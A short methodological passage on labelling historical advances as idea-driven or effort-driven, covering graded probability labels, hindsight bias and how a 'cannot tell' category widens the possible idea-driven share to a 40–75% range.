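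**Graded labels** let a judge give a 55% chance that an advance was idea-driven, instead of treating it like a clear case. They preserve more information than two categories, but hindsight can distort them too. In Mandel's experiments, knowing the solution made people more confident when they called it obvious, so a judge's 90% may be less reliable than it looks. Training in self-assessment may not fix this. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* found that after a task, people remembered their earlier confidence as closer to their actual performance than it had been, and that training made no significant difference.

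A **"cannot tell" label** is useful when the records are too thin for even a rough probability. Suppose the judges label eight advances as idea-driven and five as effort-driven, and can't tell about another seven. Leaving out those seven gives an idea-driven share of 62%, but this assumes that poorly documented advances resemble well-documented ones. They may not, because expensive projects may leave better records than quick ideas, or companies may keep their engineering secret. Without any assumption about the seven, the idea-driven share of all 20 could be anywhere from 40% to 75%, before allowing for sampling error or mistakes in the other 13 labels.
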